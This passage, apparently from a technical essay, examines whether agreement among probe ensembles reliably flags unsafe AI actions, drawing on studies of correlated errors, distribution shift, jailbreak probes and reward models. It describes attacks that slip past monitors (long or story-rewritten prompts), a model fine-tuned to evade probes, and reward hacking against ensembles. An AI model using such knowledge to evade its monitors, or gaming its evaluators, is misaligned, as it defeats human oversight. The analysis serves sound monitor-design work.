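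Probes with hidden layers can also produce extreme scores in another way. Many use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero. As an input moves outward along a straight line, each hidden unit eventually stays on or off, after which the network is a linear function of distance. The logit then typically grows without limit, and the score approaches 0 or 1. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves that, under mild assumptions, common uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers settle at a fixed level on such inputs. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the corresponding results for methods that combine several networks. If the members' logits all grow in the same direction, the members agree with near certainty, and if the directions differ, they conflict. Either way, their disagreement doesn't keep rising as the input moves farther out. Real activations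 don't go to infinity, so how close a probe comes to this limit depends on the data.

### Visible and invisible uncertainty

For complete language models, there are estimates of how much of the error disagreement can detect. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the loss on next-token prediction. Even the true probabilities would incur some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If E is this irreducible loss, then

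average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E).

The first bracket, the visible part, is the improvement from pooling the members' predictions, and it is zero when they all agree. When the pool averages log-probabilities, we can compute this part from the predictions alone, without knowing which token came next. The second bracket, the invisible part, is the error that remains after pooling. It includes everything that the members' shared architecture and data prevent them from learning.

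The same split applies to probes. If the deletion in the branch example is unsafe and E is zero, the five probes have an average loss of 3.428 nats. Averaging their logits reduces the loss to 3.426, so less than a tenth of one percent of the error shows up as disagreement among the probes.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts across several families of public language models and a set of small models they trained themselves. The visible part shrank as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between about 0.08 and 0.20, so models ten times larger had 17% to 37% less spread. The invisible part shrank faster, with exponents from 0.17 to 0.33, or 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase. As independently trained models grow, they disagree less, but their disagreement makes up a larger share of the two parts combined.

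This favors ensembles, and so does a second test. The researchers used a stronger model as a reference and tried to predict how far the members' predictions were from the reference model's in each context. For the largest models in four public families, the spread among members explained 27% to 54% of the variation in that distance, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. Entropy did better for the small models.

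The visible fraction is still a minority, and extrapolating the trends to a trillion parameters gives 13% to 33%, depending on the family. The upward trend also depends on E, which nobody knows exactly. The fraction rises with size for values of E that the researchers consider plausible, but if E were zero, the fraction would fall with size in all four public families they checked.

These results apply to complete models. When probes share a single language model, anything that model fails to represent can cause errors that disagreement among the probes won't reveal. Using a larger language model may reduce these errors, but it doesn't give the probes separate training histories. Even complete models varied much less when they shared most of their training before separating.

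### What disagreement measures in wide networks

Seed disagreement can be analyzed more exactly in a random-feature model, a simplified neural network whose hidden units are random and frozen, so training fits only the weights on their outputs. Members of an ensemble differ in which hidden units they drew. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied such models when they have more hidden units than training examples and little or no penalty on the weights.

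They proved that the average of infinitely many of these models equals a single model with infinitely many hidden units, trained on the same data. So μ in the earlier split is the infinitely wide model's prediction, and

variance across seeds = average squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide model.

Disagreement then measures how much we would expect the prediction to change if the model had more hidden units. When the members agree, extra capacity would make little difference, but the infinitely wide model could still be wrong. In the "explosive" example, no amount of capacity would show which of the two coordinates mattered.

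If the random features follow a normal distribution, the variance is also proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. The multiplier is inversely proportional to D − N − 1, where D is the number of hidden units and N the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, going from 1,101 units to 11,001 reduces the variance a hundredfold without any new data. Even in this favorable case, the variance only ranks inputs by uncertainty, because its size depends on the width. With ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ranking can also differ substantially from the Gaussian process's, and they urge caution in safety-critical uses. Their theorems cover regression with a frozen hidden layer, so they can guide expectations about MLP probes but don't prove how those probes behave.

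Trained networks show a similar decline. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 image classifiers trained from different seeds into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Kirsch averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. Disagreement fell as the groups grew, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Sampling theory predicts this, because averages of larger groups lie closer to the overall average. Unfamiliar images also became slightly harder to detect from the disagreement.

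Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like a large ensemble, averaging over many of its own parts to produce an output. Kirsch found that ensembles of ten digit classifiers disagreed less as the networks grew wider, even on pictures of clothing, while accuracy hardly changed. Ten different subnetworks extracted from a single wide classifier disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, so a network may contain variety that doesn't show in its output. Kirsch presents this as a hypothesis, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

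The digit experiment had one result in the ensemble's favor. As the networks grew wider, disagreement became slightly better at distinguishing clothing from digits, with AUROC rising from 0.824 at the smallest width to 0.842 at eight times that width, even though the amount of disagreement fell sharply. A fixed cut-off, such as the standard deviation of 0.05 in lmprobe's guide, therefore becomes easier to satisfy when a developer makes a gate's probes wider.

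### How often five probes miss together

The harm from shared errors depends on how often every probe misses the same unsafe case. Suppose each of five probes misses 10% of unsafe cases, and the gate approves a case only if all five classify it as safe. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the same case with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 unsafe cases.

A beta-binomial model allows for correlation between probes' errors. It gives each unsafe case its own probability q that a randomly seeded probe will miss it, and draws q from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Given q, the probes' errors are independent. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, the mean miss rate is a/(a + b) and the correlation between two probes' errors is 1/(a + b + 1). A mean of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 require a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

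Once k members have missed a case, the probability that the next one also misses it is (a + k)/(a + b + k). The first probe misses with probability 0.1. If it does, the second misses with probability 1.1/2 = 0.55, the third with 2.1/3 = 0.70, the fourth with 3.1/4 = 0.775 and the fifth with 4.1/5 = 0.82. Multiplying them gives

0.1 × 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.775 × 0.82 ≈ 0.0245.

All five probes miss the same unsafe cases about 2.4% of the time, over 2,000 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The ensemble still misses only a quarter as many unsafe cases as a single probe.

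| Correlation between members' errors | Unanimous misses per 100,000 unsafe cases | Chance that the fifth probe misses after four have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 61 | 38% |
| 0.37 | 1,250 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2,450 | 82% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes unanimous misses about 60 times as common as they would be if the probes missed independently. The last row describes fully trained logistic regressions with an L2 penalty, where five probes are no better than one.

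The row for 0.37 is close to a value measured for language models trained to judge other models' answers, though not for probes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two of these judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed to the panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge. Independence is a poor assumption even for models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Probes on the same activations have more in common than any of these models do, so a correlation of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

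The pairwise correlation still doesn't determine how often all five probes miss the same unsafe case. Suppose the probes behave as a single probe in half of all cases and err independently in the other half, with a miss rate of 10% in both halves. The correlation is again 0.5, but all five now miss 5% of unsafe cases, about twice the 2.4% under the beta-binomial model. Adding members barely reduces this rate, because nearly all the unanimous misses come from the half where the probes act as one. Under the beta-binomial model, going from five members to ten would cut unanimous misses to 1.3%.

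Developers can avoid choosing between such models by counting how many labelled unsafe cases every probe misses. In a set of 500, the beta-binomial model predicts about 12 and the half-and-half model about 25. If the probes' misses were independent, there would be almost none. The count applies only to unsafe cases like those in the set.

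## Does disagreement rise when the data shift?

Developers need labelled examples to count the unsafe cases that every probe misses, and they have the fewest labels for inputs they did not anticipate. Disagreement can be measured without labels, so it would be most useful on those inputs, if probes that agree on familiar data start to disagree when the data change.

### Ensembles on distorted images

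The best-known evidence for ensembles comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers with several methods for estimating uncertainty and tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, they grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. A group of predictions that are 90% confident and 70% correct has a gap of 0.2.

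Every method got worse as the distortion increased. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an ensemble of ten networks with different random initializations had the lowest calibration error at the stronger levels of distortion, and the highest accuracy. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, did better still, but on CIFAR-10 five networks gave most of the gain. Temperature scaling, which corrects a single network's confidence using held-out data, worked well on ordinary images but much less well on distorted ones.

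On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, ensembles had clearly higher squared error in their probabilities than a method that learns a distribution over one network's weights, even though that method was the least accurate on ordinary digits. When Ovadia and colleagues showed the digit classifiers images that were not digits, most methods still made confident predictions.

These results are about the ensemble's averaged prediction, which can become less confident either because the members disagree or because each member becomes less certain. A gate that checks the spread relies on the disagreement.

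### Conflict between members or doubt within them

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. For a yes-or-no score p this equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches 0.5 at p = 0.5. The ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly:

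2p̄(1 − p̄) = 2s² + average over members of 2pₖ(1 − pₖ)

where s is the standard deviation across members. For the five probes in the branch-deletion example, the total is 0.0657, of which disagreement makes up 0.0002, or about 0.3%. The rest is the members' own doubt.

If disagreement gave a separate warning of unfamiliar data, ensemble members would disagree more on a shifted image than on a familiar one about which they were individually just as uncertain. Abe and colleagues tested this on ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five members. Their shifted data included newly collected photographs, images from another source and synthetic distortions. The variance among members' predictions was higher on shifted images overall, as earlier work had found. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly identical for familiar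 and shifted data. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or statistically insignificant.

So the shift made individual networks less certain, and the spread grew with their uncertainty. If probes behave the same way, an unfamiliar request that every member confidently scores near 0.03 will have about the same spread as a familiar request with those scores, and the gate will approve both. The spread will grow on unfamiliar requests that pull the scores towards the middle, but a gate that checks the mean escalates those anyway. Abe and colleagues studied complete image classifiers, not probes. Their comparison is also an average over many images, so the spread may still help distinguish individual cases with equal scores.

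Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network could reproduce the ensemble's gains. Four small networks and one wider network reached nearly the same squared error and improved on much the same images. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no benefit under medium or heavy distortion. The findings are compatible because Abe and colleagues picked a larger network that matched the ensemble's performance, which the doubled networks did not. The predictor's quality seems to be what matters, whether the improvement comes from more members or from more capacity in one network.

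### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

A bolder claim is that the disagreement rate can estimate the error rate itself. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and training set but different seeds, then measured how often their predictions differed on unlabelled images. If each network has error rate ε, the disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same image. In most experiments it was close to ε.

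They explain this by calibration. If 10% of seeds vote unsafe on a case, two randomly chosen seeds disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the votes are calibrated, 10% of all such cases are unsafe. A random seed is wrong on 90% of the unsafe cases and 10% of the safe ones, so its error rate is also 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The disagreement and error rates match in this way for every vote share, so their averages over all cases are equal too. Calibration here is a property of the share of votes across all possible seeds, not of individual members' scores.

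Suppose the data shift so that 40% of these cases are unsafe, but the seeds vote as before. Disagreement stays at 0.18, and the error rate becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Fully trained logistic regressions with an L2 penalty give the same answer whatever the seed, so their agreement is a calibrated measure of confidence only if the probe never makes a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between disagreement and error is at most a measure of the votes' calibration error. Computing that measure requires labelled test data, which they acknowledge defeats the purpose of using unlabelled data. Andreas Kirsch and Yarin Gal responded with a note in 2022. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) cites both the note and the original paper for the result that disagreement equals error under calibration, so both of those works rely on calibration.

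Jiang and colleagues measured how well the condition holds with and without a shift. The CIFAR networks in the table were trained on 10,000 examples.

| Training data → test data | What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | initialization only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | training examples only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | initialization only | 0.681 | 0.595 |
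| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | training examples only | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| photos → photos | last layer's initialization, data order, augmentation | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| photos → cartoons | last layer's initialization, data order, augmentation | 0.672 | 0.210 |
| cartoons → photos | last layer's initialization, data order, augmentation | 0.136 | 0.133 |

The CIFAR rows involve no shift. On CIFAR-100, networks that differed only in initialization disagreed about nine percentage points less often than they erred, so their disagreement understated their error rate even on familiar data. Networks trained on separate examples disagreed slightly more often than they erred.

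The last three rows use PACS, a collection of photos, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The two networks in each pair started from the same pretrained weights, apart from a new last layer, so these experiments are the closest of the set to probes on a shared language model. When networks trained on photos were tested on cartoons, their disagreement rose from 3% to 21%, while their error rate rose from 2.5% to 67%. A developer who used disagreement to estimate the error rate would have expected 79% accuracy on the cartoons, but the actual accuracy was 33%.

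Agreement also stopped being a reason to trust the label. Each network mislabelled 67% of the cartoons on average, and the two networks gave different labels on only 21%, so they gave the same wrong label on at least 46%. Since they agreed on 79%, at least 58% of the labels they agreed on were wrong. By the same arithmetic, at most about 2.5% of the labels they agreed on for photos were wrong.

For networks trained on cartoons and tested on photos, disagreement estimated the error rate almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues found that, for pretrained networks, disagreement approximately equaled the error rate in all but three pairs of training and test domains. The disagreement rate alone is not enough to identify the failures. It was 21% for photo-trained networks on cartoons, where the estimate failed, and 25% for cartoon-trained networks on artworks, where the true error rate was 26%.

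Schirmer and colleagues studied disagreement between 19 vision models, mostly of different designs, on distorted CIFAR images. They fitted a straight line relating disagreement on familiar images to disagreement on distorted ones, then used the same line to extrapolate the error rate. The estimates could be very accurate for mild distortions, but the linear relationship disappeared as calibration error grew.

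Schirmer and colleagues also tested whether disagreement on an image reveals that the image is distorted. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10, the best measure, based on the distance between two models' predicted probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.829 for a single model's confidence. Checking only whether two models chose different labels did worse than using a single model, with an AUROC of 0.795. Another distance measure was among the best at detecting distortion but the worst at estimating the error rate, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to changes that did not affect their accuracy.

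### From an average to one decision

Even a perfect estimate of the average error rate would not show which decisions are wrong. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which disagreement equals error although the votes are not calibrated. Half of all cases belong to group A, where 10% of seeds vote unsafe and 25% of cases are unsafe. The other half belong to group B, where 20% of seeds vote unsafe but no cases are unsafe.

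| | Seeds voting unsafe | Cases that are unsafe | Disagreement between two seeds | Error rate of a random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Group B | 20% | 0% | 32% | 20% |
| Average | 15% | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |

Disagreement gives the overall error rate exactly. But the probes agree more in group A, where they make more mistakes and all the unsafe cases are. A gate that approved group A for its higher agreement and escalated group B would send reviewers only safe cases.

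Average disagreement can still be useful for monitoring. If it doubles from one month's traffic to the next, the developer has a good reason to label a sample and measure the error rate directly. This doesn't require trusting the probes' agreement on any particular action. Steady disagreement is weaker evidence that the error rate is steady, because errors can rise a lot while disagreement stays the same.

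### Three seeds on degraded brain scans

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, a recent study of brain-tumour scans, tested disagreement among three networks that were trained on the same scans and differed only in their random seeds. The researchers degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, brightness distortions and contrast changes, then compared the three-member ensemble with a single network.

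Under the most severe uneven brightness, the single network's calibration error rose by about 25%, but its uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement between networks trained from different seeds rose by about 23%, and under severe blur it rose by about 31%. Disagreement responded to degraded scans far more than one network's confidence did, which is good evidence for using it as an alarm.

The study measures disagreement as a variance, so its increases of 23% and 31% correspond to increases of roughly 11% and 14% in standard deviation. If a probe ensemble's standard deviation rose by 14% from 0.03, it would reach 0.034, which is still in the high-confidence band of lmprobe's guide. An increase of this size shows up in an average over many cases but would rarely push a single case over a fixed cut-off.

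Although disagreement rose, it became slightly worse at locating errors within a scan. The AUROC for separating wrongly labelled points from correct ones fell from about 0.87 to 0.86.

The corruptions were synthetic and did limited damage. Under severe brightness distortion, the single network's overlap with the reference segmentation fell only from 0.900 to 0.882, where 1 is perfect. On scans from the challenge's official validation set, a related ensemble made a more serious error by missing small separate tumours entirely. The researchers could not tell from the challenge's results whether disagreement would have flagged those scans. The members were also complete networks, not probes on shared activations.

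### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

*Latent Undertow* (2026) measured how much accuracy language-model probes can lose when the data shift. David, Fomin and LeVi trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same mixture, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.998. They then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the other 28, and tested on the one left out. Average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the kind of probe, and accuracy fell from over 99% to around 80%.

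One dataset consists of 2,500 harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools over several turns. The five probes each classified between 0% and 2.9% of them correctly. These percentages add up to 6.2%, so at least 93.8% of the conversations must have been flagged as malicious by all five probes. A gate that blocked conversations when all five probes flagged them would have blocked nearly all of this dataset.

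These probes differed in architecture and in which tokens they read, so they had more room to disagree than five probes of one design trained from different seeds. They did disagree on another dataset of harmless tool use, where two probes classified over 99% of the 5,000 prompts correctly and the other three got between 0.2% and 22% right. This disagreement would have alerted a developer to the second dataset but not to the first. David and colleagues trained every probe with the same seed, so their results don't show how much probes from different seeds would disagree on either dataset.

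A smaller shift had a similar effect on probes that read the same token. The researchers added ordinary typing errors to each prompt, about three characters on average. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the linear probe, which reads the last token of the user's message, caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before the change and 85.4% after it. An MLP probe on the same token lost 12.5 percentage points. The typing errors had changed the activation itself, and a more flexible classifier didn't help. Appending a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens and retraining the linear probe to read the end of it reduced the loss to 0.6 points. All five members of a seed ensemble on the original token would read the same altered activation.

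The Gemini probes from Kramár and colleagues had similar trouble with long prompts and with other shifts in the data. The sliding-window probe, which handled long prompts well, missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Adding long prompts to the training set cut an attention-pooled probe's misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost.

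### Why a severe shift can reduce disagreement

Probes that miss nearly every attack rarely disagree, because two probes can disagree on an attack only if one of them catches it. If each probe catches a share c of attacks, the two disagree on at most a share 2c.

Kramár and colleagues' averaged linear probe caught 86% of short attacks and 0.9% of long ones. If probes trained from other seeds have the same rates, two of them could disagree on up to 27% of short attacks, because each misses 14%. They could disagree on at most 1.7% of long attacks, and five of them would unanimously pass at least 95% of long attacks, regardless of how their errors were correlated. Under the same assumption, five seeds of the attention-pooled probe, which caught 12% of long attacks, would unanimously pass at least 39%.

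The supposition is uncertain because the published rates come from the best of 100 seeds on validation data. However, every seed of the linear probe uses the same averaging that caused the probe's misses. The limit also applies only to votes. Scores below the threshold can still spread out, for example from 0.03 to 0.3, so the standard deviation may rise while the vote remains unanimous.

### How close the probe studies come to a direct test

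A direct test would train many seeds of one probe, run them all on data unlike the training set, and record for each case whether they agree and whether they are right. Among these studies, Kramár and colleagues come closest. They trained 100 seeds of each architecture, and all their test sets differed from the training and validation data.

Their results suggest that performance varies between seeds under shift, widely for some architectures. The best seed on the test data often did much better there than the seed with the lowest validation loss, so the validation data had not revealed the difference. Even so, choosing a seed by validation loss instead of using the median seed improved test loss by only 0.008 on average, while the gap between the best architecture and the averaged linear probe was 0.039.

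In this comparison, Kramár and colleagues summarize each seed by a single loss over nine test sets, which weights the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss rate. That loss doesn't show whether two seeds miss the same attacks. Their uncertainty estimates are also wide. For cascades of a probe and a language model, most settings have overlapping error bars. When they resampled their seeds to compare two of the best architectures, one beat the other 51% of the time, close to chance.

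The other two studies each include a different part of the test, but both used only one seed. David and colleagues had 29 datasets to leave out, and Khatri compared verdicts case by case.

Combining the three designs would take little compute, since the probes can share stored activations. On the harmless tool-use conversations that all five of David and colleagues' probes flagged, linear probes trained from different seeds would almost certainly agree in nearly every case. Their linear probe was right on 0.4% of these conversations, and if every seed is equally accurate, two seeds can disagree on at most 0.8%.

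## Which differences between members make agreement more informative?

Agreement is stronger evidence when the members differ in more than their seed, for example in their training examples, layer, design or underlying language model.

The split of the error into variance and shared error shows why. Suppose each member trains on its own random sample of examples. Let μ_D be the average score over seeds for one sample D, and let μ now be the average over samples as well. Then

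average of (μ_D − η)² = variance of μ_D across samples + (μ − η)²

where η is again the true probability that the action is unsafe. In a seed ensemble, everything on the left is shared error, which disagreement can't reveal. Varying the sample turns the first term on the right into disagreement. The second term stays hidden, because members make that error on average whatever sample they draw. The same equation holds for layers, language models or anything else that varies.

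| What differs | What members still share | Errors that disagreement can reveal | Errors that stay shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Examples, labels, layer, design, language model | Leftovers of initialization | Almost all others |
| Training examples | Source of examples and labels, layer, design, language model | Dependence on particular examples | Shortcuts that hold throughout the source, systematic mislabelling |
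| Layer or design | Examples, labels, language model | Blind spots of one layer or pooling rule | The same shortcuts and labels, features the language model lacks |
| Language model | Examples, labels, much of the pretraining text | Features that one model failed to learn | Wrong labels, misconceptions common in text |
| Kind of monitor | Definition of harm, often examples and labels | Weaknesses of reading only activations or only text | Wrong labels, facts that no monitor sees |

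The rows run from most shared to least, but a change lower in the table doesn't always reveal more than one above it.

### Different training examples

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten logistic-regression probes to detect toxic responses by Google's Gemma-3-1B, each on its own 500 examples. The probes had an L2 penalty, so changing only the seed would have made no lasting difference to their weights. Training on different examples gave weight vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Wehner and Fritz infer that the probes are less likely to fail in the same way or to be fooled together, but they did not measure how often the probes made the same mistakes.

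Probes with different weights can still make the same mistakes. For example, two probes with weights (1, 1.73, 0) and (1, 0, 1.73) also have a cosine similarity of 0.25. If the three activation coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, the two logits have a correlation of 100/103, or 0.97, so the probes would rank almost all inputs the same way. Wehner and Fritz rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, but correlated coordinates still make some directions vary far more than others.

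One of their experiments allows a rough check of this inference. They fine-tuned the language model on toxic comments with a penalty for activations that the probes scored as toxic, which gave the model an incentive to evade the probes. They then tested those probes and two held-out probes, which were trained on other examples and not used in the penalty. With ten probes in the penalty, the AUROC of those ten was 0.016 lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and that of the held-out probes was 0.014 lower. With only one probe in the penalty, its AUROC was 0.032 lower and that of the held-out probes was 0.010 lower, which fits the inference better. Both comparisons come from a single run that Wehner and Fritz describe as noisy, so they are weak evidence.

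Training on different examples adds some variety. In Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, it raised the disagreement rate from about 60% to 70%. But probes trained on different samples from the "explosive" training set would all learn the same shortcut. Wehner and Fritz also took all their labels from one toxicity classifier, so if it systematically mislabels sarcasm, all ten probes will learn the same error.

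### Different layers and designs

Developers already combine probes from several layers, mainly for accuracy. *Telling FIBS* (2026) averages the outputs of probes on six layers to detect sabotage and deception. Different layers seem to carry different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe using activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of jailbreaks, and that probes using fewer layers consistently did worse.

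Combining probes of different designs can expose a large error that probes of a single design would share, if the designs differ in what causes the error. Kramár and colleagues' averaged linear probe missed 99% of long attacks and their sliding-window probe missed 3%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 96% of them. Five averaged probes trained from different seeds would have agreed on nearly all of those attacks. Probes of different designs can still share an error if its cause is common to all of them. David and colleagues' five designs unanimously flagged at least 93.8% of one set of harmless conversations.

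Probes that differ in all these ways can still learn the same shortcut from the training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes for a writer's language proficiency across layers, probe types and model sizes, and found that they tended to rely on the language and topic of the text rather than on proficiency.

### Different pretraining seeds

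The clearest evidence on how much a shared language model matters comes from reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score responses by how much people would prefer them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five at each size differed only in their seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

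The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. To find errors that accuracy didn't show, Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and the others score its choice. When a reward model chooses the highest-scoring of many candidates, it tends to choose one it overrates.

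| Reward models scoring the chosen summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| The one that chose it | 2.88 |
| Others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model | 2.63 |
| Others fine-tuned from different pretrained models | 2.35 |

Before selection, the average was 0.67 in all three rows. Reward models with the same pretraining revealed 0.25 of overrating, and those with different pretraining revealed 0.53, about twice as much. The true amount may be larger, because all 25 reward models learned from the same preference data.

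Ensembles also did better when their members had different pretraining seeds. The researchers used ensembles of five reward models to choose among 64 summaries and counted how often the chosen summary beat one written by the original summarizer. The rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it could share the other models' errors, but a prompted language model that wasn't trained on those data also favoured ensembles.

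Using disagreement as a warning added little. Subtracting the standard deviation across members from the mean score lowered the pretraining ensemble's rate from 90.0% to 89.5% and raised the rate for the smallest models from 72.1% to 73.1%.

Ensembles reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of improving its answers. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so measuring disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

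### Sharing part of the training

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread members lose when they share only the first part of their training. They trained small character-level language models, then branched off copies that started from the partly trained weights and saw the remaining text in a different order. If f is the fraction of training that the members share, the share of the independent-seed spread that they lose is approximately

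0.857 × f^0.445.

Sharing the first tenth of training loses 31% of the spread, and sharing half loses 63%. Extrapolating to 90% shared training gives a loss of 82%. The branches that split last in the experiment shared 62.5% of training and kept between 25% and 38% of the spread, depending on model size. Each size had only one parent model and one independent comparison, so the exponent is uncertain.

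Pairs of low-rank adapters had even less spread, only 9% to 18% as much as independent seeds. Each pair was trained on one of the same partly trained models, which stayed frozen, and the adapters restricted every change to a product of two thin matrices. Giving the adapters more capacity lowered their individual losses, but even the largest had less than half the spread of branches that could change every weight. The adapters also used different optimizer settings from the branches, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap.

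A developer could instead train members to disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this by rewarding one branch for predictions that differed from its parent's. At full strength, the reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread, so the ensemble's combined prediction barely changed. Most of the new disagreement came from making one member worse. A gate that used such an ensemble would escalate more cases without having much more information about them.

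That reward applied to ordinary training text. Anumasa and colleagues trained classification heads to differ on blurred images, and those heads did get better at detecting unfamiliar images, so it may matter which inputs the developer trains members to disagree on.

None of these experiments used probes on one fixed language model, so applying their results to such probes is an inference. The branching law can't provide a figure for these probes. They share all of the model's training, so f is 1. At that value the law predicts an 86% loss of spread, although two identical language models have no spread at all. Any spread between the probes comes from training the probes themselves, which the law doesn't describe. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models could change their internal features during fine-tuning. Training a probe doesn't change the language model's features, so probes probably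 share at least as many errors as reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, but a direct comparison could show otherwise.

### Different language models

A developer can go further and train members on language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one public multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. On the second, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8.

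Models with different names may still be largely the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

A safe-or-unsafe verdict has only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often two models fail on the same case. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured this for five language models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.65. In the earlier calculation, even a correlation of 0.37 made unanimous misses over a thousand times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. Failures on arithmetic may overlap more or less than failures to recognize danger, but these figures are no reason to treat a second developer's model as an independent check.

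Moving a probe to another language model requires the developer to run that model on every case. That model's activations show only how it processes the transcript, not the internal state of the model that proposed the action, and access to that state is much of the reason for using a probe.

### Different kinds of monitor

Another option is to pair a probe with a monitor that reads text. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two external classifiers, which are separate language models fine-tuned to recognize harmful exchanges. On about 7,000 exchanges from people attempting jailbreaks, the probe's ranking correlated less with the better classifier's ranking than the two classifiers' rankings did with each other. Averaging the logits of the probe and the better classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers, and it used less compute.

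Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the errors of the probe and the external classifier are more independent. They measured the correlation between predictions, which could be low simply because one monitor is noisy, but the mixed pair also performed better, which supports their conclusion. They chose each pair's weights using the test data, which inflates the results, though equal weights did nearly as well for the mixed pair.

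The probe and the external classifiers are not fully independent. The probe learned from probabilities that another fine-tuned classifier had assigned to the training exchanges, so it could inherit that classifier's mistakes. The external classifiers were trained on the same kind of synthetic data, under the same written definition of harm. Neither monitor can account for facts missing from the transcript, such as whether the company keeps backups.

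The production version escalates a suspicious exchange and then weighs the two logits almost equally. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an earlier cascade of two external classifiers. At the earlier rate, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so the counts are too small to show that the mixed system is safer.

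### When something searches for approval

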